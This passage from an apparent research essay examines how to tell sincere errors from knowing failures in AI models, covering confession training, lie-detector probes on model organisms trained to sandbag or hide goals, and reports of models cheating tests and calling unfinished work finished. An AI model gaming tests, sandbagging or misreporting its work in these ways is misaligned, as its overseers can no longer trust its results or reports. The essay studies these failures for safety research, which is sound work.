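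This is direct evidence that training can correct an error a model believes. But Yang and Jia had correct labels for every answer, and the model had already learned the relevant facts. The research assistant's developers have no such labels for long assignments, and the assistant may have learned nothing about how the chatbot behaves in those assignments.

Training a model to admit uncertainty asks for less, because it need not know which of its answers are wrong, only how often answers of that kind are. In a common scheme, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when

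p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that a model's learned uncertainty may not match its true chance of being right. When the two differ, a sincere error can persist. For example, the assistant might be 95 percent sure of a kind of conclusion that is right only half the time, though feedback on enough such conclusions could teach it to be less sure.

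That feedback again requires someone to know which conclusions were right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that correct answers are usually unavailable for open-ended work and suggests substituting agreement between repeated answers or between models. Agreement would not have exposed the errors on Li and colleagues' difficult questions, where GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer at least 70 percent of the time.

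According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some rewards that combine accuracy with well-matched confidence give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, since it can then be confident that it is wrong. Training with such a reward could lead a model that had been making errors unknowingly to make them knowingly.

### An experiment with known and unknown flaws

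The honesty experiments mostly started from claims the model knew were false, so they cannot show how well the same training works on false claims the model believes. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model the same wrong goal but different knowledge about that goal.

The researchers might train the copies to improve chatbots on tasks where a higher benchmark score always meant a more honest chatbot, then keep the copies that chose a higher score over a more honest chatbot when they could not have both. Some of these copies would also read documents explaining that their developers consider the score misleading. To help check which copies had learned this, the researchers would ask them neutral questions in other contexts and perhaps use probes. They would then give every copy confession training on unrelated work and compare how often each group confessed to pursuing the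 score.

If the training only makes models report what they believe, confessions should increase among the informed copies and hardly change among the others. An increase among the uninformed copies would suggest that confession training also helps models find errors. To test that explanation, the researchers could ask copies without confession training to spend as long rechecking their work as the trained copies do. Another group could receive accuracy training, with correct labels showing when the score had misled them.

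The hardest part might be keeping the goal the same in both groups. A copy that learns its developers object to the score may stop pursuing it, so the researchers would have to confirm that the informed copies still pursue it before asking them to confess.

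## Experiments with lie detectors and probes for deceptive intent

Honesty training depends on a model's willingness to report its failures, while a lie detector is supposed to work without it. Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on many of the same models and reached very different conclusions about how well the detectors work. Neither study set out to measure how a detector responds to a false statement that the model believes.

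### Four ways to detect a lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. One is a second language model that acts as a judge. It reads the conversation, including the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer), and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied. The researchers used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge, counted ratings of 8 or more as lies, and removed the system prompt so that the judge could not just read an instruction to lie.

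The unrelated-questions detector looks for signs of lying without needing the model's reasoning. After the model makes a statement, researchers ask it 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and record how likely it is to answer "yes" rather than "no" to each. A classifier trained on known lies learns which patterns of answers tend to follow a lie.

The other two detectors are probes on the model's internal activations. The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is trained on short factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive. It scores every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer and averages the scores. Cooney and colleagues designed the Did-You-Lie probe themselves. Researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then apply the probe to the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no. The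 training examples include both lies that models admitted and lies that they denied, so the probe cannot rely on the yes or no alone.

The classifier and the two probes each score an answer and flag it as a lie if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests.

The experiments use two measures of success. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it clears. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so it does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect detector scores 1.

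### Lying on instruction and lying after training

In the first experiment, the researchers asked trivia questions to 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Some prompts encouraged honesty, while others pushed the model to lie through direct instructions, pressure or roleplay. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer.

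All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.95 or higher on most of the stronger models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning.

A model that lies because its instructions say so may be very different from one that hides a goal it acquired in training. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore trained 13 model organisms with seven kinds of secret. These included assuming that the user was a woman, inventing citations about AI safety, and deliberately getting mathematics questions wrong when they were in English. To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret behaviour, collected a model's responses to it, and trained the model on those responses without the prompt. The resulting organisms mentioned their secrets in their reasoning but denied them when asked.

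The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on this reasoning too, so a model might have been reciting it. They therefore also set new tasks in which the belief would matter even though nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. On tasks like this, the organisms built from Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the learned gender 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those built from the older Qwen 3.5 27B. On 94 percent of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

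The median performance of the classifier and both probes was much worse on these organisms than on the same base models prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

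Part of this fall comes from the thresholds. The Apollo probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. Its threshold was based on ordinary requests and was evidently wrong for questions about secret behaviour.

To look for other causes of the failures, the researchers told a model without the special training, through its system prompt, to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie had weakened that probe.

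The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it. The test included only lies whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning.

### Whether the earlier organisms were lying

Cooney and colleagues checked models' beliefs carefully because they doubted that earlier model organisms had been lying. In three of the seven families they surveyed, the developers had tested only whether the models behaved as intended. The models in one of these families did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

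Other developers had tried to establish a belief but could not rule out that the model had learned only a reflex. For example, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data, but the hints clearly pointed to it. The model might have learned the word and concealed it, or it might have learned only what sort of hint to give. The best evidence of a belief came from an earlier set of models trained to secretly believe that the user was a particular gender, but the model trained to assume the user was a woman still assumed a man in 23 percent of Cooney and colleagues' tests.

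This makes earlier results ambiguous. When a detector classified a model organism's false denial as honest, it may have missed a lie, or the organism may not have been lying. When it flagged the denial as a lie, it may have detected deception or some other effect of the training.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem. One widely used test asks models multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right one when the question seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues used another AI model to check the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's answers. It disagreed with the official answer in 34 percent of the cases labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled as honest. They are unsure how much this affected published results, but some of the answers labeled as lies may have been honest.

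Smith and colleagues argue that careful testing alone would not remove the difficulty. They compare a model with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The owner could test this by acting obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog stops whining. Researchers can similarly test a model by changing what its listener seems to believe, but they need a separate test for each behaviour.

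Roleplay can make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive or writing fiction. In one benchmark scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asked whether they were safe. Gemini described its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring him that they were. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model seems to have been writing a scene. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their own roleplay prompts may have led models to sincerely adopt the false belief.

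Researchers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. A hungry dog that ignores a cupboard probably does not believe there is food in it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a language model wants, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that act as well as talk, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

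They consider written reasoning a sound but incomplete source of labels for current models. If researchers count a response as a lie only when the model writes in its reasoning that it is lying, they will label every unstated deception as honest. A probe that did well on such data might be detecting talk about deception instead of deception. This objection also applies to Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms.

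### Stronger probes

A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that probes could detect lies about hidden goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. They trained their probes on far more data, 163,016 transcripts called FIBS. Half contained a knowing falsehood that could be identified from the transcript alone. About three-quarters came from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

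Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes could also learn more complicated patterns. A simple probe for these organisms uses one layer of the model and has about 5,000 parameters. Their "axial" probe is a small neural network of the kind that language models are built from. It has 7.6 million parameters and uses six layers at every token of the last question and answer.

They tested it on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and on their own Bird Labs model, which secretly steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider. They asked each organism about its own goal and about the others' goals, so that some denials were lies and others were true. Then they removed the organism's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

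The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.91. It was 0.997 for Bird Labs and lowest, at 0.63, for the mathematics organism. With thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies from Bird Labs and 5 percent from the mathematics organism, with a median of 40 percent.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question about truthfulness. This had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught a median of 39 percent of the lies. The comparison can reveal a lie even when the model always answers "Yes", because the probability of "No" can still rise slightly after a lie. If developers can see these probabilities, the probe added little in this test.

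### Why the two studies disagree

The headline figures exaggerate the conflict. Cooney and colleagues' 0.65 is a median balanced accuracy, while 0.997 is the AUROC for a single organism. A detector that catches 40 percent of lies and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69,

which is not much higher than 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers, whereas Cooney and colleagues set theirs on unrelated requests.

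Some of the improvement is real. On the seven organisms that both studies used, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The axial probe did better on the gender organisms (0.95 against about 0.83) but slightly worse on the mathematics organism (0.70 against about 0.74). These results are for transcripts that included the reasoning. When the reasoning was removed and the question about truthfulness was added, the axial probe's median on the same organisms was 0.90.

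The design of the probe explains at least part of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. So the axial design accounts for roughly half of the gap if the simple probe uses its best layer, and all of it if it uses its worst. The studies also differed in training data, questions and some base models, and the researchers did not measure these effects separately.

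Like Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, but this did not remove the doubt about how to identify a lie. For example, the mathematics organism wrote in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English, and then denied it. Such denials are lies by the usual standard, yet the probe missed nearly all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal in those conversations.

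To support this, they let the organism answer a mathematics question wrongly before asking about its goal, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They interpret the rise as evidence that the example made the model believe it had the goal. But the wrong answer was now part of the conversation, which made the denial more like the lies in FIBS, where the transcript contains the evidence. The AUROC may have risen because this kind of lie was more familiar to the probe. The result leaves open whether the probe failed on this organism or the model's reasoning was a poor guide to its beliefs.

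### A denial with no goal behind it

The Bird Labs model also provided a control. It had no goal to promote for users marked as free customers, so its denials to them should have been true. A probe that responded only to lying would score these denials no higher than honest denials of other goals, giving an AUROC of about 0.5, but the measured AUROC was 0.745.

One explanation is that the model still partly represented the goal when talking to a free customer, since the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. Another is that the probe responds to something besides lying, such as the subject of the question. The questions about Bird Labs differed in subject from the questions about other goals, whichever kind of customer was asking.

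The difference was consistent but small. At the threshold that caught 94 percent of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free customers. The control therefore barely weakens the result for Bird Labs. It weakens the results more for the two gender organisms, whose AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83. If a model that isn't lying can score 0.745, much of a score slightly above that may come from something other than lying. None of the other organisms had a control like this, so how much is unknown.

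### What a detector does with a sincere error

These experiments mostly compare true statements that a model believes with false statements that it does not believe. They leave out false statements that it believes, usually on purpose. Cooney and colleagues dropped trivia questions that a model got wrong under a neutral prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests probes on models playing characters who deny known facts, discards questions that the assistant answers wrongly when it is not playing a character. Excluding these questions makes sense in a study of lying, but it means that a detector of lies and a detector of falsehoods could get the same score.

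Llama 3.3 70B's false trivia answers provide indirect evidence of how the judge would treat sincere errors. The judge was given many of these answers without any reasoning and hardly distinguished them from true ones, so it cannot have been flagging answers merely because they were false. A sincere error reads the same as a lie without reasoning, so the judge would probably leave most sincere errors unflagged too. If the model did write out its reasoning for a sincere error, that reasoning would contain no plan to deceive.

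A probe is expected to treat a sincere error as honest. The closest thing to a test of this is the Bird Labs model's denial to free customers. The probe did not flag the denial as deceptive, which was correct if the denial was sincere. Yang and Jia's probe could not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones that the models seemed to believe. Both results fit the expectation, but neither study directly compared lies with sincere errors.

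Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, and a judge labelled the answers by whether they were false, not by whether the model believed them. Every probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This does not establish that probes can detect falsehoods a model believes, because the models probably knew that many of their false answers were false, as in earlier work on censored models. The researchers also left out the 81 to 92 percent of answers that were neither clearly false nor fully truthful, and for some models the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize topics or official phrasing.

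To test what a lie detector responds to, researchers could use questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time. They would compare the detector's scores on those answers with its scores on the model's correct answers, and with its scores on a second model that knows the truth but has been told to give the same wrong answers. If the sincere errors scored like the correct answers, the detector would be responding to belief. If they scored like the lies, it might be responding to some trace of falsehood or doubt, which would make it a worse lie detector but more useful for finding mistakes.

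The fictional research assistant would be a harder case than trivia, because its activations may contain no trace of the error. A judge reading the assistant's reasoning might notice that the assistant never tested the chatbot on long assignments. But the judge would then be finding the flaw by reviewing the research, which requires understanding it well enough to see what is missing.

### Sorting failures that someone has found

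A lie detector becomes more useful for sincere failures once someone has found the flaw by other means. In the earlier example of 100 flawed reports, the model knew about the flaws in 20. Once reviewers have identified all 100, they may want to know which ones the model got wrong knowingly. The table compares two detectors that each wrongly flag 2 percent of sincere reports.

| Share of lies the detector catches | Chance that the model knew, if flagged | Chance that the model knew, if cleared |
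|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 13% |
| 90% | 92% | 2.5% |

Before using either detector, the reviewers would estimate a 20 percent chance that the model knew about any given flaw. If the weaker detector, which performs about as well as the axial probe did on the median organism, flags a report, they have strong evidence that the model lied, but they learn little if it clears the report. If the stronger detector clears a report, they can be fairly confident that the model made a sincere mistake.

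The right next step for the reviewers depends on whether the assistant knew that its report was wrong. If it did, they have reason to search its other work for things it concealed and to ask what it gained. If it was sincere, they would do better to look for the belief behind the mistake and recheck every report that relied on the same benchmark. Treating a sincere mistake as a lie could lead developers to spend their effort on honesty training instead.

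Neither detector would have helped the reviewers find the 80 sincere but flawed reports, because the model represents them as true, just as it does the 900 sound ones.

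## What the failures of models in use show about sincerity

In the experiments on honesty training and lie detection, researchers had installed or provoked most of the models' flaws, so they had some idea of what the models knew. Models also oversell, cheat and make mistakes in ordinary work. These failures are more realistic, but nobody planted them, so observers have to infer what the model believed from what it had seen, what it wrote and how it answered questions afterwards.

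### Unfinished work reported as finished

Ryan Greenblatt gives a detailed account of such failures in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. He found that the two models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear.

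In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program start one job while it waits for another, and to make the program interruptible. The model wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions, and it again left part of the job undone without mentioning it.

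Another time, a model ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines, and the model turned out to know about it. In a third case, a model wrote a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but when asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the flaw at once.

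The model seems to have knowingly failed in its report on the machines, since the error messages were in its context. The case of the faulty questions is less clear, because the model may not have looked for a flaw until someone asked. Greenblatt is unsure to what extent many of his examples reflect bad motives rather than a lack of skill.

He also suspects, with less confidence, that the models avoid discovering flaws. They tended not to test a whole program from start to finish, even when he asked, and instead ran narrow tests that were likely to pass. A model with this habit could be sincerely unaware of a fault that a proper test would have exposed. The fictional research assistant might have settled on short factual questions in the same way.

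This is one expert's experience, supplemented by what others told him, and his tasks were unusual because they were often hard to check and he often left agents running unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when people work closely with a model on typical programming. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, oversells less. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on certain groups of tasks, but he does not know how widely that applies. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more, though he had also started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely.

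### Reviewers that believe the report

An obvious remedy is to have a second copy of the model review the work. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases if he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions, but it was less reliable on harder work. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some reviewers believed misleading write-ups of what an agent had achieved, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers who weren't told to look for it were much more likely to miss it. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

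In one project, several agents tried in parallel to raise the same score, and Greenblatt asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One agent had cheated blatantly. A careful reader could have worked this out from the merging model's summary, but the summary did not point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time combining and tuning the results. When he asked the model about cheating, it immediately confirmed that the agent had cheated.

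That model knew about the problem, but a reviewer persuaded by a misleading write-up does not, so its favourable review is a sincere failure. A misleading claim can therefore become an honest belief as it passes from one agent to the next. If the last agent was helping to assess a new system's safety, the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about could enter the assessment this way.

Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to his own projects solved about 80 percent of one aspect of the problem and 50 percent of another. Designing them took human judgement. Reviewers seemed to be worse at judging a project when its agents were already using periodic reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects that the agents' work had become better at passing that kind of review, and that this helped it pass somewhat different reviews too. He did not test any of this in a controlled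 experiment.

### Competing explanations

Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He argues that developers often grade hard-to-check tasks by how good the result looks, so training rewards a model for skipping the parts where it might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. For example, Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can work with at once. Runs that went over the limit may have failed in training, so training would have rewarded finishing early.

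He suspects that the models' behavior comes from a patchwork of learned habits, which he calls "subconscious", combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation (inventing plausible reasons after the fact). He does not think the models have a coherent hidden aim or are sabotaging his work on purpose. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar mixture. The model fabricated input data, cited sources it had not consulted and used narrow points of wording to reason its way around explicit limits, but Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

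If graders rewarded work for looking complete, the feedback was faulty, and the result is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization. Greenblatt thinks faulty incentives are the main cause, but that poor generalization may contribute. He does not know how much of the behaviour would remain if training incentives were perfect. Someone who sees only the finished model's behaviour cannot easily tell the two causes apart.

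It is also hard to tell whether a model believes its own excuses. When an AI reviewer pointed out that Opus 4.5 had skipped part of a job, it sometimes cited "time constraints" that did not exist. When questioned, it agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop. Greenblatt gives this confession little weight because he doubts that the model has much more insight into its motives than another AI reading the same transcript would.

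To stop agents from quitting early, he required them to write a set sentence before exiting, saying that they had thoroughly completed the task. They sometimes wrote it when the task was not thoroughly completed, which he calls clearly a lie. Yet he also reports that he has never seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Both remarks could be right if the model treated the sentence as something it had to write to exit rather than as a statement about its work.

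Some readers of the post disagreed with his interpretation. One thought that attributing the behavior to "subconscious" habits was too generous, and that the models were simply trying to produce whatever training would have rewarded. Another distinguished an AI that does not try very hard from one that tries hard at alignment research and makes innocent mistakes. This reader argued that the innocent mistakes might be the more serious problem, because people can already see the lack of effort in everyday tasks, while the mistakes of an AI that was trying could convince both people and the AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's site asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it, and added that knowing one's limits is a skill that current models largely lack.

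Lack of skill alone does not explain the pattern well. Random incompetence should sometimes make a model underrate its work, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model say that it might have done a bad job. The models also tended to skip parts of a task when it was hard to see whether they had been done, and they responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to an AI reviewer's objections. These observations fit equally well with a model that deliberately works out what its graders will notice and with one that never thinks about graders but has habits that training selected because they fooled graders.

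In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to getting useful work from models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

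He fears an outcome he calls "Slopolis", in which even highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, possibly without recognizing that it is poor. At the beginning of 2025 he had instead expected blatant cheating that people could often spot afterwards but would struggle to eliminate. He now considers Slopolis more likely around the time that AI fully automates AI research.

### Cheating that the model recognizes

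Some models clearly can recognize that they are cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes many examples. In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program did none of the computation. It searched the scoring system's running code for the correct answer, returned that, and switched off a step needed to time the program accurately, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

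A model's answer afterwards shows that it can recognize an exploit when someone points to it, but not that it recognized the exploit while acting. METR therefore tried forbidding the behaviour in advance. It added four instructions to another task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR cautions that o3 might have seen the tasks as a game or found the scientific story contrived. Even so, cheating with the prohibition in context is much stronger evidence that a model failed knowingly than condemning the exploit later.

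o3 hid very little. It usually described its exploits accurately in its output, and its private reasoning matched. This makes it an example of knowing failure without scheming, even in the broad sense of the word. METR contrasts such models with an older system that learned to exploit the scoring of a boat-racing game. That system had no general knowledge of what people intended by the game, so it could not have known that anything was wrong.

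o3's understanding was not uniform, however. On some tasks it reliably answered that its exploits did fit the user's intentions. How often it cheated also depended on the tests. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the entire scoring program.

Newer models still cheat. Anthropic gives them coding tasks that no honest solution can complete and counts how often they try to cheat the tests, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that tells them not to. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an article on Anthropic's safety report for that model, gives these rates.

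| Model | Attempted cheating, ordinary prompt | Attempted cheating, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All the rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, as they would be if Anthropic had made 40 attempts with each model and prompt. If so, the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent would be only three attempts.

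Opus 4.7 improved most when told not to cheat, so it could evidently recognize most of these exploits. Under the ordinary prompt, it might have thought that any way of passing the tests was acceptable, or it might have known otherwise and stopped only when the rule was explicit. The 12.5 percent of cheating that remained is better evidence that the model failed knowingly, unless it did not see that the rule applied. Telling a model not to cheat does not always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, *Reward Hacking* reports that Opus 4.6 cheated 24 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6 percent of the time when told not to cheat.

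### False claims of completion

Attempted cheating differs from falsely claiming to have finished. A model can exploit a test and say so, as o3 did, or leave a job undone and report success without exploiting anything, as Opus 4.5 did with the async conversion. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5* includes a test for false claims run by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Comparing the 29 percent with Opus 4.7's 45 percent can't show which model is more honest, because the two figures measure different things on different tasks.

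Apollo classed these claims as lies, but a model could also make such a claim sincerely if it misread the task or trusted its own faulty check. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

OpenAI looked for less artificial failures by taking the openings of real coding sessions among its own staff and having GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue them in a simulation. A monitor graded each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor rated GPT-5.5 as slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all of the misalignment was minor. Only 0.01 percent of either model's continuations reached level 3, and none reached level 4. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. The monitor grades behaviour, and a model could do any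 of these things through an honest misunderstanding.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for one of the models that Greenblatt used, describes a case in which the model seemed to recognize that an omission was deceptive and made it anyway. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the report on a later model, finds that honesty had improved quite a bit. GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, cheated so much that METR could hardly measure its abilities, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks that would take a person 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

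### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A misgeneralized goal should lead a system wrong in a consistent direction. The sphere agent kept following its partner, and did not wander off at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by running them repeatedly on the same tasks. They split the total error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

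Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The incoherence of the errors is variance divided by total error.

| Model's answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 and 18, equally often | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In all of these, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It rose especially sharply when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than usual on a problem. Larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally or less coherent on hard ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, though that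 is often impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

In a further experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate a simple mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. This gave the models a known objective. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

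Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. If the research assistant chose a different kind of training method each time it faced the same decision, with scores sometimes better and sometimes worse, it would be hard to argue that it was pursuing the score. Such inconsistency would also count against a hidden scheme that required consistent action over a long period. But the researchers think their findings make research on reward hacking and badly specified training goals relatively more important, because these problems cause systematic errors.

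Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise without a model becoming more erratic. If training cuts the squared bias from 16 to 4 while the variance stays at 4, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The measure also requires a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, which open-ended tasks rarely have. The research dates from the summer of 2025 and used models well behind current ones.

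Researchers can also miss a consistent aim because of the target they score against. An agent that aims to make its work look good might cut a different corner in every run and write a flattering report each time. Its errors would look scattered if researchers scored its results against the correct answer, but systematic if they scored whether its reports overstated the work. Greenblatt's observations and those of Hägele and colleagues could therefore both be accurate. Whether errors are scattered or systematic doesn't show what the model believed, since a sincere misconception can produce consistent errors and lies can vary from run to run.

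### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to reverse it three days later because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. OpenAI explained in early May that its usual evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

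The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thought its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If users tend to approve of flattery, the feedback itself favoured it, so this was a case of faulty reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

Whether GPT-4o believed its own praise made little difference to finding its flattery. A test comparing its replies to good and bad ideas could have exposed the flattery either way. Users noticed it within days because it was visible in the replies, which supports Carlsmith's view that ordinary faults come to light early. A subtle error in a long piece of research would have been harder for them to notice.

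### Telling sincere from knowing failure

The easiest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it a direct, neutral question. In many of Greenblatt's cases the model admitted the problem at once, so people could catch much of the misleading work without a lie detector. The admission is weaker evidence of what the model knew earlier. Greenblatt is unsure whether the information was prominent to the model while it wrote its report, or whether it was available to the character that the model presents to users.

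Stating the rule beforehand helps to show whether a model doesn't know what people want or disregards it. A model that had misunderstood the user's wishes should stop once someone explains them, as Opus 4.7 mostly did. If it carries on, observers can ask the model whether its plan complied with the rule. A "no" would be fairly strong evidence that it knowingly broke the rule, while a "yes" would suggest that it had not understood the rule. METR used both methods with o3 but reported them for different tasks.

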